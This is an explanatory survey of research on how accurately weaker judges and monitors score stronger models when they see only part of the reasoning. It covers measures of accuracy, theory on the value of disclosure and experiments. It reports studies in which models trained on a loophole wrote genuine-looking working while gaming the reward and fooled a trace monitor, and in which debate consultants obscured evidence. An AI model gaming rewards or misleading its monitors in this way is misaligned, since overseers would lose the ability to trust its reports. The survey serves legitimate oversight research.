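# How accurately weaker judges score stronger models when they see only part of the reasoning

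## The setting, the kinds of partial access and the measures of accuracy

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably do. Amodei and colleagues gave an early definition in 2016, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) repeats, as the problem of using a limited amount of human oversight effectively when aligning AI models in training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman and colleagues, shifted the emphasis from the supervisor's limited attention to the supervisor's limited skill, and applied the term to "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". The supervisor no longer has to be a person, since *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes any weak evaluator, and *The 2026 Singapore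 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a search for techniques by which less capable systems could oversee more capable ones. Most of this work remains experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading developer using such protocols in production.

In much of this research, a judge, which may be a model or a person, scores a model's output. Researchers also call the judge an evaluator, grader, monitor or verifier. A weaker judge is worse at the task than the model it scores. It can't reliably check the output by solving the problem itself, so its accuracy depends heavily on what it gets to read.

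In an example physics problem, a stronger model has to calculate how far from a table a solid ball lands after rolling from rest down a ramp that levels out at the table's edge. The model writes a solution in ten numbered steps and puts the distance in a box. In step 4, it uses the moment of inertia of a hollow ball (two thirds of mass times radius squared) instead of that of a solid ball (two fifths). The later algebra is correct, but the error makes the boxed distance about 8 per cent too short. A weaker model, which would often fail this problem on its own, then has to mark the solution.

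Real test items are much harder than this one but have the same structure. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-numbered solutions by three frontier models to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. They labelled 130 solutions as fully sound and 83 as ending in a wrong answer. The other 24 reached the correct answer despite an error in the working, so a judge that checks only the final answer would pass them all. This can happen when a later slip cancels an earlier one.

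### What a judge may see

The material a judge sees can come from three sources. One is the scored model's own reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text it writes while working towards an answer. In the example, the trace is the ten steps.

A reference is information from outside the output, such as the correct distance from an answer key or a physicist's worked solution. It is privileged information if the judge sees it and the scored model does not. A reference can make a judge's marks more accurate even if the judge reads the steps no better, because the judge may only be comparing the model's final number with the correct one.

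The remaining source is an interested party, who picks or writes text in order to move the verdict. In consultancy one stronger model argues for one answer before the judge, and in debate two argue against each other. The selection matters: in consultancies with human judges, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. (In amplification the overseer instead splits the question up and uses model answers to the parts.)

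Experiments often give the judge several of these at once. Experimenters can then attribute a gain to one of them only if they vary each separately, as Yeadon and colleagues did when they kept each solution fixed and changed only what the judges learned about the reference answer.

What the judge sees from any one source can vary in both amount and form. Amount is how much of the reasoning the judge sees. Form is whether the judge sees a prefix (the first part, cut at a chosen point), a summary, selected quotations or the whole trace. Suppose a ten-step trace has a mistake in step 4. A three-step prefix and a three-sentence summary of the whole trace may be equally long, but the prefix ends just before the mistake, and the summary leaves it out, perhaps describing the step only as "applied conservation of energy". A quotation of step 4 alone is shorter than either and contains the whole mistake.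 From here on, "disclosure level" refers to both the amount and the form of what the judge sees.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates legibility, which is whether a human can follow the text, from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output. A model rated both on a scale from 0 to 4. When the researchers encoded traces or rewrote them in a fictional language, legibility fell to between 0 and 50 per cent of the maximum. When they deleted paragraphs or an important step, coverage fell, but the remaining text often stayed perfectly readable, so a judge given such a trace has no obvious sign that anything is missing.

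### Why access is partial in practice

One reason judges see only part of the reasoning is its length. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, puts the reasoning behind a response at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Longer reasoning also costs more. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output although customers cannot see them, and a customer who obtained the full text would pay again for a judge to read it.

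The greater obstacle is that ordinary customers of the large commercial providers cannot get the full text. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers receive a summary written by a different model or, by default on newer models, an empty field. They get the complete reasoning only in encrypted form, so that they can send it back in the next turn of a conversation. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and provides summaries on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* likewise describes providing summaries instead of raw thoughts.

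OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for withholding raw chains of thought. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, add that rivals could train their own models on the traces, and that models sometimes write dangerous information in their reasoning that never reaches the answer. They also record exceptions, such as a pilot risk assessment in which participating developers gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, raw chains of thought under agreed terms.

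These policies affect which reasoning researchers can score. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) set out to score the reasoning of nine models but left out GPT-5.4's because it was returned as ciphertext. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned only summaries, which the researchers scored while warning that such summaries can be unfaithful to the underlying reasoning. Research on raw traces therefore relies largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or on a developer's own staff, such as Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Yeadon and colleagues instead asked frontier models to return their working as numbered steps. This produces a complete written solution, but the models may have done further reasoning that no judge saw.

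*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts these materials into four access tiers, ordered by how close they are to the model's computation.

| Tier | What the judge has | What the step from the tier above can lose or distort |
|---|---|---|
| I. Internal computation | Activations and causal pathways inside the network | (starting point) |
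| II. Raw reasoning trace | The tokens generated before the final answer | Factors that drove the answer and that the text omits or misrepresents |
| III. Processed trace | A summarised, filtered or compressed version | Hedging, backtracking and self-correction; the summary may also overstate coherence or add unsupported claims |
| IV. User-facing explanation | The account in an interface or report | Fidelity to the reasoning, where the text serves clarity, company policy or persuasion |

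Suppose the raw trace of the ball problem contained a line such as "two fifths or two thirds? go with two thirds for now". A weak judge could pick up on that line without knowing any mechanics, but a tidy summary would probably drop it. The losses between Tiers II and IV are still mostly argued for rather than measured, because Li and colleagues ran their own experiments on Tiers I and II and left the effects of summarising to future work.

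### How to measure whether the judge is right

In the simplest set-up the judge either flags a solution as faulty or passes it. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Sensitivity is the share of faulty solutions that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound solutions that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the mean of those two shares:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

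A judge that guesses at random scores 0.5, and so does one that gives every solution the same verdict.

Plain accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of scored answers that are in fact correct. If sound solutions make up a share *b* of the test, then

accuracy = *b* × specificity + (1 − *b*) × sensitivity

When *b* is near 1, accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity and very little on the judge's ability to catch errors. The invented numbers below show this effect for 1,000 physics solutions, 940 right and 60 wrong.

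| Judge | Wrong solutions flagged (of 60) | Right solutions passed (of 940) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything unread | 0 | 940 | 94.0% | 0.500 |
| Reads five of the ten steps | 45 | 846 | 89.1% | 0.825 |
| Reads all ten steps | 54 | 846 | 90.0% | 0.900 |

The judge that reads nothing has the highest accuracy, 94 per cent. In the lower two rows, reading the second half of each solution cuts the number of missed errors from 15 to 6 but changes accuracy by less than one point. A plot of accuracy against the number of steps read would be almost flat and could wrongly suggest that the later steps were useless.

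The problem also arises with real judges. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3 per cent were violations. The stricter judge caught 76 per cent of the violations and passed 85 per cent of the clean responses; the more lenient one caught 57 per cent and passed 92 per cent. The lenient judge had the higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, but the stricter one had the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. The choice of measure matters when comparing models because, as the paper shows, the difference a judge reports between two models' rates of misbehaviour is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J. This is sensitivity + specificity − 1, or twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The judge that reads five steps has a J of 0.65, so a true gap of ten percentage points between two models would appear as 6.5.

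Balanced accuracy also has weaknesses. It gives a missed error and a false alarm equal weight, regardless of how much harm each does in practice. It also doesn't show how many alarms are false. Of the 139 flags that the five-step judge raises, only 45 are correct. Its precision depends heavily on the number of cases in the rarer class. With 60 faulty solutions, a measured sensitivity of 0.75 has a margin of error of roughly eleven points either way, and this alone makes the balanced accuracy uncertain by more than five points. When the judge instead chooses between one right and one wrong answer, as in many debate experiments, the classes are equal by design and plain accuracy is not misleading.

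A solution can also be called "faulty" because its final answer is wrong or because its reasoning is. Of the solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, 65 per cent had correct final answers and 55 per cent had sound reasoning. A judge may be good at assessing final answers but bad at assessing reasoning.

A verdict can also be right for a bad reason. The judge of the ball problem might flag the solution because it distrusts a perfectly good equation in step 7. Some studies therefore require the judge to locate the error. Yeadon and colleagues defined the target as the earliest step that commits to a false claim. Trying an approach and dropping it does not count as an error, and neither does an unproved but plausible statement. Their main score, exact localization, is the share of all faulty solutions for which the judge both raised a flag and named the right step. *The Error You See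 Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) uses another common score: it takes the share of sound traces that the judge clears and the share of faulty traces in which it finds the first wrong step, and combines them in a harmonic mean, labelled F1. A judge that passes everything gets 0 on this scale, where balanced accuracy would give it 0.5. (The ordinary F1 score, which Collot and colleagues criticise for ignoring correctly passed items, is a different calculation under the same name.)

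Locating errors is hard for experts too. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, annotators agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 86 per cent of pairwise comparisons, but on the exact step in only 43 per cent. In the main study, one set of labels came from physicists and another from a debate between two models. When both sets gave an exact step, they matched about half the time, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Localization scores are uncertain because they are measured against labels like these.

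### Disclosure curves and plateaus

A disclosure curve plots a judge's accuracy against the disclosure level. A plateau is a part of that curve where further disclosure adds no measurable accuracy. Prefixes are easy to place on the horizontal axis because they run from none of the trace to all of it. But forms such as a summary, a quotation and half a trace have no natural order, so a line drawn through them would mean little.

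As of late 2026, no published study appears to plot a weaker judge's accuracy against the fraction of a stronger model's reasoning it sees, so the claim that accuracy levels off is still a hypothesis. Comparisons of a few conditions are more common. Davies and Bearman want developers to report how well monitors detect harmful behaviour from a model's actions alone, from its reasoning alone and from the full context. They call the gain from access to the reasoning "uplift". Such a comparison can show that seeing the reasoning helps, but not the point in the trace after which seeing more of it stops helping.

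A curve can go flat for at least three reasons, and the ball problem can produce each of them. Steps 5 to 10 contain only algebra that follows correctly from step 4, so a judge that spotted the wrong moment of inertia in step 4 gains nothing by reading on. A judge that never learned the moments of inertia gains nothing from step 4 either, even though that step contains the evidence. And if the judge could already mark the test problems almost perfectly from the boxed answers, further reading could barely raise its score.

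Li and colleagues report an actual case in which the reasoning trace added nothing to a monitor's accuracy. They gave an open-weight model, DeepSeek-14B, factual questions with a false claim in the prompt that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option. A GPT-5.4 monitor then judged whether the claim had changed the model's answer. Given the question, the trace, the final answer and the correct answer, it was right on all 22 cases. A rule that used only the final answer was also right on all 22, because every changed answer was the endorsed option and every unchanged answer was the correct one. Since both had perfect scores, the test doesn't show what the trace might contribute when the final answer alone is not enough to tell.

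Their other case study is good evidence that full access does not guarantee good marking. Three OpenAI models formed a jury to mark security analyses of computer code as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Each juror saw the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer. On analyses by DeepSeek-14B, the jury chose the right label 42 per cent of the time, whereas always choosing "correct" would have scored 53 per cent. Across three analysed models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses "incorrect". In one failure, the jury accepted a model's claim that null characters embedded in a string would cause a buffer overflow, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character. Two human annotators working from the same inputs agreed with each other moderately well, and far better than the jury agreed with either, which suggests that the material was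 usable. The jurors were not obviously weaker than the models they marked, and no condition gave them less to read, so the experiment measures accuracy at only one level of access and for a somewhat different kind of judge.

The legibility and coverage ratings by Emmons and colleagues are an example of measures close to their ceiling. Five models solving difficult tasks scored between 95 and almost 100 per cent on both. These ratings are of traces, not judges, but measures of judges can have the same problem, because a real improvement would barely show on a scale with so little room left. The ceiling can also be below 100 per cent, because a judge that found every true error would still lose marks where the experts' labels gave the wrong location for an error.

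Further experiments can separate these explanations. If a stronger reader benefits from the same additional text, the text contained useful information that the weaker judge missed. If no reader benefits, harder items will show whether the test had left any room for improvement. It is reasonable to conclude that the text added nothing for that task only if there was room and even capable readers did not benefit.

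## Theory: what more disclosure can and cannot do for a judge

As an ideal judge sees more of the reasoning, its average accuracy can level off but never fall. Real judges break several of the assumptions behind this result.

### Why an ideal judge never loses by reading more

An ideal Bayesian judge starts from correct probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule on whatever it reads, and gives the verdict with the highest expected score. Suppose it would pass a solution after reading the first half of a trace, and then it reads the second half. If it still passed the solution whatever the second half contained, its average score would stay the same. It changes its verdict only when the new text gives the other verdict a higher expected score, so its average score can't fall. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves this the same way, by keeping the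 old action available.

In symbols, let *x* be the first half, *y* the second half and *u*(*a*) the score for verdict *a*. Then

E[ maxₐ E(*u*(*a*) | *x*, *y*) | *x* ] ≥ maxₐ E(*u*(*a*) | *x*)

The left side is a judge's average score when it chooses after reading *y*, and the right side is its average score when it chooses before. The inequality applies to plain accuracy, where every correct verdict scores 1. It also applies to balanced accuracy if a correct pass scores 1/(2*b*) and a correct flag scores 1/(2(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the base rate. It holds only on average, so the second half can still mislead an ideal judge about a particular solution.

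The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general version in the early 1950s. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that one source of information is at least as useful as another to every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever the decision, exactly when the second is a noisy version of the first. Observing two things is always at least as informative as observing one of them, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes as a property any sensible ordering should have. A prefix therefore ranks below the whole trace, and so does a summary written from the trace alone. But nobody can in general reconstruct a summary from a prefix or a prefix from a summary, so the theorem doesn't rank those two.

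Further reading gains nothing when the verdict that was best after *x* remains at least as good as the alternative after every *y* that could follow. Suppose a judge thinks after five steps that a solution is 80 per cent likely to be sound, so it passes the solution and is right 80 per cent of the time. If the remaining steps would lower that probability to 60 per cent in a fifth of cases and raise it to 85 per cent in the rest, the judge would pass the solution every time and still be right 80 per cent of the time. If they would lower it to 30 per cent in a fifth of cases and raise it to 92.5 per cent in the rest, the judge would flag the solution in the first group of cases, and its accuracy would rise to 88 per cent (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.925).

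Accuracy can therefore level off even while additional text changes the judge's confidence a good deal. Experimenters could detect this by recording the judge's probabilities as well as its verdicts. Accuracy can also stay flat at first and rise later. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) discusses earlier work on conditions under which the first small amount of information has no marginal value.

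### Why a real judge can get worse

A real judge follows its own rule, which may not be Bayes-optimal. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) points out that Blackwell's theorem doesn't guarantee that better data won't hurt when a fixed rule isn't Bayes-optimal. Suppose a judge flags any solution it thinks is at least 10 per cent likely to be faulty. After reading a prefix, it puts the chance of a fault at 5 per cent, so it passes the solution and is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Reading the rest of the trace would raise that chance to 12 per cent in a third of cases and lower it to 1.5 per cent in the others. The judge would then flag a third of the solutions, and about 88 per cent of those flags would be wrong. Its overall error rate would rise to about 30 per cent, even though its probabilities are correct throughout. The 10 per cent threshold might be sensible where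 a missed fault is very harmful, but it lowers accuracy.

According to *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023), many non-Bayesian updating rules guarantee that some information is never worse than none, but only Bayesian updating guarantees that more information is always at least as good and sometimes strictly better. A non-Bayesian judge could therefore gain from reading half a trace and then lose some of that gain by reading the rest.

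An invented example shows how this could happen with step-by-step marking. Each trace has ten steps, and each unsound trace has exactly one error. In 80 per cent of unsound traces, the error is in the first half. If the judge reads the step with the error, it flags that step with probability 0.8. It also wrongly flags each sound step it reads with probability 0.06, independently of the others. It flags the trace if it flags any step.

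| | Judge reads five steps | Judge reads ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound traces passed | 0.94⁵ = 0.734 | 0.94¹⁰ = 0.539 |
| Unsound traces flagged, if the judge reads the error | 1 − 0.2 × 0.94⁴ = 0.844 | 1 − 0.2 × 0.94⁹ = 0.885 |
| Unsound traces flagged, if the error comes later | 1 − 0.94⁵ = 0.266 | (no such traces) |
| All unsound traces flagged | 0.8 × 0.844 + 0.2 × 0.266 = 0.728 | 0.885 |
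| Balanced accuracy | (0.728 + 0.734) / 2 = 0.731 | (0.885 + 0.539) / 2 = 0.712 |

Reading on raises sensitivity by 16 points and lowers specificity by 20. The arithmetic reduces to a single formula for a judge that reads *k* steps:

balanced accuracy = 0.5 + ½ × *F* × (1 − *f*)^(*k* − 1) × (*c* − *f*)

Here *F* is the share of errors that fall within those *k* steps, *c* is the probability of catching an error and *f* is the probability of flagging a sound step. Going from five steps to ten multiplies *F* by 1.25 and the next factor by 0.94⁵, or 0.734. The product is 0.92, so the judge loses about 8 per cent of its margin over chance.

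If the false-flag rate *f* is 0.02 instead of 0.06, balanced accuracy rises from 0.79 on the first half to 0.83 on the whole trace. The break-even rate is about 0.044, above which seeing the second half lowers accuracy. The catch rate *c* does not affect whether the second half helps or hurts, as long as *c* exceeds *f*, so at a false-flag rate of 0.06 this judge would still do worse on the whole trace even if it became better at spotting errors.

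The loss comes from the rule for combining flags. Suppose errors are equally likely at each step within a half. A Bayesian judge with the same noisy impressions of all ten steps would flag the trace if there was one suspicious step in the first half or two in the second. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.735, against 0.731 from the first half alone, so even perfect use of the later steps would add less than half a point here. An experiment with a few hundred traces could not distinguish that gain from no change, and would probably miss the two-point loss as well.

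The loss may be smaller in practice than the independence assumption implies. A judge that wrongly flags one step because of unfamiliar notation will probably flag every step that uses it, so its false alarms will be concentrated in fewer traces. The experiments described later address whether real judges lose accuracy on longer prefixes.

### How much the reasoning can add

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on how much a judge can gain from reading a trace. In its setup, a prompt *X* leads to a trace *Z*, and the output *O* depends on both. The judge sees the prompt and trace but not the output, and must detect a property *Y* that depends only on the prompt and output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The Bayes-optimal judge averages the probability that each possible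 output has the property, weighted by how likely that output is given the prompt and trace.

Uplift, written δ, is the accuracy of this judge minus the accuracy of an equally ideal judge that sees only the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*))

where *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is the mutual information between property and trace, the average reduction in uncertainty about the property when a judge who knows the prompt also reads the trace. If that is 0.02 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), uplift can't exceed 20 percentage points. The bound is only useful for fairly uninformative traces, because at 0.5 nats it reaches 100 points, and a yes-or-no property can carry up to 0.69.

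A trace can also be informative about the output but useless to the judge. Some of its information may concern the property being judged, and the rest concerns everything else about the output. For example, a trace might reveal a program's variable names and layout without hinting that the program will cheat. Anwar and colleagues therefore call a link between trace and output necessary but not sufficient for uplift.

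In this model, an ideal judge that sees the prompt and the output gains nothing from the trace, because the property being judged depends only on the prompt and the output. In the ball problem, such a judge would work out the correct distance itself and compare it with the boxed one. A weaker judge can't do that, but the trace helps it by breaking the calculation into steps small enough to check. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out this kind of advantage, where the relevant information is easier to extract from the reasoning than from the output. Their ceiling therefore does not limit how much a weaker judge can gain from seeing the trace as well as the answer. It also does not directly apply when the judge has to assess whether the reasoning is sound, because soundness is a property of the trace itself.

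A practical judge's accuracy differs from the ideal judge's by at most √(2ε), where ε is no larger than the sum of two errors. One, the information gap, is the judge's error in predicting the output from the trace. The other, the elicitation error, is its error in recognising the property even when it knows the output. The judge that never learned the moments of inertia has a large elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate with current models, and cite cases in which misleading rationalisations distracted judges. The information gap matters more if a model writes in a private code. A copy of the same model is then the best judge, because it predicts the outputs perfectly and so has no information gap.

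Their experiments show how a judge can read the whole trace and still lack information. They used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter models on tasks with a loophole. The judge that read the traces was a model of similar size, so it was not clearly weaker. In a mathematics task, any negative answer earned the same reward as the correct one. Even when the reward did not depend on the judge, the model learned to write genuine-looking working, with correct intermediate steps, and then exploit the loophole in its answer. The judge's accuracy fell sharply. Adding a reward for satisfying the judge made this worse, but a further reward for keeping the trace and output closely linked largely prevented it.

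In a coding task, coverage on the scale of Emmons and colleagues was 0.8 out of 4 after training on the task reward alone, compared with 2.6 with both additional rewards. Legibility stayed close to 4 in both cases. However, in a third task, translating mathematical statements into a formal language, the estimated information and the judge's accuracy were only weakly related.

### Checking a trace one prefix at a time

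*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyses judges that learn to check reasoning step by step. In prefix verification, the judge reads the problem and the steps so far, then decides whether the last step is valid, assuming the earlier ones are correct. Accepting a bad step is a soundness mistake, and rejecting a good one is a completeness mistake. When checking a whole trace, the judge must name the first faulty step. Naming one too late is a soundness mistake, and naming one too early is a completeness mistake. For example, if the hollow-ball error is in step 4, answering "step 7" or "no error" is a soundness mistake, and answering "step 2" is a completeness mistake.

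Balcan and colleagues prove that checking prefixes and checking whole traces are equally hard to learn. A prefix checker can mark a whole trace by running on each prefix in turn and stopping at its first rejection. A whole-trace checker can mark a prefix if someone pads the prefix with a step that every candidate judge would reject. Each conversion preserves the limits on both kinds of mistake. A good prefix checker can therefore stop at the first error in a faulty trace, but it must read every step of a sound trace before accepting it.

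The number of mistakes a judge makes during training can depend heavily on how strict it must be. Suppose it starts with 1,024 candidate rules for checking steps, one of them perfect, and an expert corrects it after each mistake. If it follows the majority of the rules that still fit the evidence, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most ten mistakes. If it must never accept a bad step, it can accept a step only when all the remaining rules classify it as good, and in the worst case it makes 1,023 completeness mistakes, meaning it rejects good steps.

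In that worst case, each rule rejects a different one of 1,024 possible steps. Allowing a single soundness mistake cuts the total from 1,023 mistakes to one, because the judge can accept everything until the expert points out the bad step. For some puzzles, requiring perfect soundness adds no mistakes, while for one geometric family of rules, the number of mistakes is unlimited unless the judge is allowed at least a certain number of soundness mistakes. The main theorem identifies a quantity, the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension, that gives the exact minimum number of mistakes for each number of soundness mistakes allowed.

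A judge trained in this way can make an unreliable model much more reliable. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of producing a correct next step whenever the earlier steps are correct. Its chance of getting ten steps right in a row may be only about one in a thousand. In Balcan and colleagues' procedure, the judge checks each proposed step and asks for another whenever it rejects one. With one model, ten steps and a failure allowance of 1 per cent, the procedure needs at most 14 tries per step. It returns either a complete trace or "I don't know", and only the judge's soundness errors add to the bound on incorrect traces. A needless rejection usually just leads to another try, whereas in the ten-step example it always makes the judge fail a sound solution.

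The training data also have to include the judge's own mistakes. In one construction, the model responds to a wrongful rejection by proposing a bad step that it otherwise almost never proposes. A perfect judge makes no wrongful rejections, so a judge that learns only from its transcripts never sees this response. Balcan and colleagues prove that such a judge can need far more data to reach the same soundness.

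These results all assume that some candidate rule agrees with the expert on every step, and that each step can be judged from the text before it. A weaker judge may have no such rule. If it cannot understand the physics, the theorems do not guarantee that practice will help.

### Arguments that carry a limited amount of information

So far the judge has read the steps in the order the model wrote them, but in debate the models choose what the judge reads. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, represent the world as a long list of features and a question as a function of them. Two debaters take turns revealing one feature each for *N* rounds, and the judge updates its belief correctly after each one. If the answer depends on at most *N* features, either debater can reveal them all, and the judge reaches the correct answer. If it depends on *N* + 1 features,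 the judge's error, on a scale from 0 to 1, can be 1 in the worst case and ½ on average.

Parity questions, such as whether an odd number of *K* switches are on, provide the average case. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, the judge's probability that the number is odd stays at ½ until it learns the last switch's position, then becomes 0 or 1. An experimenter who stopped at 90 per cent disclosure would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that disclosing the rest would not help.

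On other questions, the features are independent pieces of evidence, and the judge can work out when to stop. Their effects on the judge's log-odds add up, and each debater does best by presenting its strongest evidence first, so each side's arguments get no stronger as the debate goes on. If the losing side has three arguments left and its most recent one shifted the log-odds by 0.5, the remaining three can shift them by at most 1.5 in total. If that side needs a shift of 2, the remaining arguments have no value because they can't change the verdict.

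Kovařík and Carey also consider arguments too small to convey a whole feature. Each argument reveals one binary digit of one feature, starting with the most significant, so that it halves the range of possible values. They assume that the influence of the features on the answer shrinks by half from each one to the next, with an overall scale *L*. The error of the debate is then at most

*L* / 2^⌊√*N*⌋

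where ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down. Four rounds guarantee an error of at most *L*/4, nine rounds *L*/8, sixteen rounds *L*/16 and a hundred rounds *L*/1,024. The square root appears because greater precision takes both more features and more digits of each.

This is the clearest theoretical case for diminishing returns from disclosure, since each further halving of the bound takes more rounds than the one before. But the result depends heavily on the assumption about shrinking influence. That assumption suits a question where a few large considerations settle most of the answer, but not a derivation in which a wrong sign in the last line is as damaging as one in the first. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the error, so the debate may still be improving between nine rounds and fifteen even though the limit stays the same.

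This model assumes that debaters make only truthful claims, because an opponent would expose a lie, but its judge naively treats their arguments as if nobody had selected them. A debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that takes its opponent a full round to explain away. The proof that an ideal judge never does worse by reading more assumes that the text is fixed, but an interested party can adapt what it writes to what the judge already knows. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) shows that in some games of this kind, extra information makes even the receiver strictly worse off.

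### What a judge's accuracy is worth

One practical use of a judge is to save expensive expert labels when estimating how often a model is right. The usual method collects verdicts from the judge on many answers and expert labels on a few, and uses the overlap to correct the judge's bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, a paper at the ICLR conference, prove a limit on the saving. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge can stretch a set of labels by a factor of at most

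1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. If the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it scores, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The factor is then at most two, so the judge saves at most half the labels.

The two judges that read the 1,000 physics solutions in the earlier invented example fall well short of that. For the judge that reads five steps, ρ² is about 0.20, so an evaluator would still need 80 labels for every 100 needed without a judge. For the judge that reads all ten steps, ρ² is about 0.29, and the evaluator would need 71. Reading the second half of each solution therefore saves 9 labels in every 100, even though it barely changed plain accuracy. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can agree with the experts at any rate from 0.5 to just below 1, have no average bias, and still save no labels.

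They checked the limit with models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor stayed below two for three judges, except when they scored Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot responses, it stayed below two for every model that GPT-4 judged. Letting a judge report probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two when the scored model was stronger than the judge.

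The proof assumes yes-or-no scores, answers drawn uniformly at random and an unbiased estimate that treats judge and model as black boxes. Its condition on the judge concerns how often the judge marks correctly, which can be quite different from how often it could solve the problems. Where marking is much easier than solving, a judge can be worse than the model at the task and still save more than half the labels. If it makes half as many mistakes in marking as the model makes in answering, the standard correction method can save up to three quarters of them. Showing a weaker judge more of the reasoning can therefore save more than half the labels only if the judge's marks become right more often than the model's answers.

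## Experiments that compare the answer alone with the answer and its full reasoning

The simplest way to test whether reasoning helps a judge is to have it mark the same answers twice, once with the full reasoning trace and once without. This doesn't measure the effect of showing only part of the reasoning. Seeing the full reasoning often makes the judge no more accurate at deciding whether an answer is correct.

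### Marking answers right or wrong

For *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) collected answers and reasoning traces from three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and from the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1. They drew 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions (NQ) has questions about single facts, HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, GSM8K has school arithmetic problems, and MATH500 has competition mathematics problems. Answers to the factual questions were only a few words long, so a judge given only the answer saw no reasoning.

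Ten judges marked the answers, but not every judge marked every set. Tu and colleagues class GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong and the other seven as weak. Each judge had to reply, without reasoning first, "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared the answers with the datasets' own answers to determine which were correct.

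The study reports how often the judge agrees with these labels, which is plain accuracy, and two error figures. "Overconfidence" is the share of all answers that are wrong and that the judge passes. "Conservativeness" is the share of all answers that are right and that the judge flags. Because both are shares of all answers, they have to be divided by the share of wrong answers and the share of right answers (the base rate *b*) to give balanced accuracy:

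balanced accuracy = 1 − ½ × (overconfidence / (1 − *b*) + conservativeness / *b*)

The correction makes a large difference on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B answered 94 per cent of the questions correctly and got 30 wrong, so a judge that passed every answer would have 94 per cent agreement. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers without the reasoning, it flagged 18 of the 30 wrong ones and passed 76 per cent of the right ones. With the reasoning, it flagged 4 of the wrong ones and passed nearly all of the right ones. Its agreement therefore rose from 75.2 to 94.6 per cent, while its balanced accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.57.

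The table shows the results of applying the formula to all of Qwen3-8B's answers on three datasets. The first figure in each cell is for the answer alone and the second is for the answer with its reasoning.

| Judge | NQ, agreement (%) | NQ, balanced accuracy | HotpotQA, balanced accuracy | GSM8K, agreement (%) | GSM8K, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2 → 33.2 | 0.67 → 0.55 | 0.64 → 0.60 | 75.2 → 94.6 | 0.68 → 0.57 |
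| Qwen3-14B | 58.0 → 36.4 | 0.67 → 0.56 | 0.69 → 0.62 | 72.6 → 94.0 | 0.67 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.4 → 36.8 | 0.60 → 0.57 | 0.66 → 0.63 | 89.2 → 94.0 | 0.61 → 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.6 → 28.4 | 0.56 → 0.52 | 0.60 → 0.58 | 89.0 → 94.6 | 0.55 → 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.0 → 41.4 | 0.68 → 0.60 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 83.4 → 93.8 | 0.57 → 0.55 |
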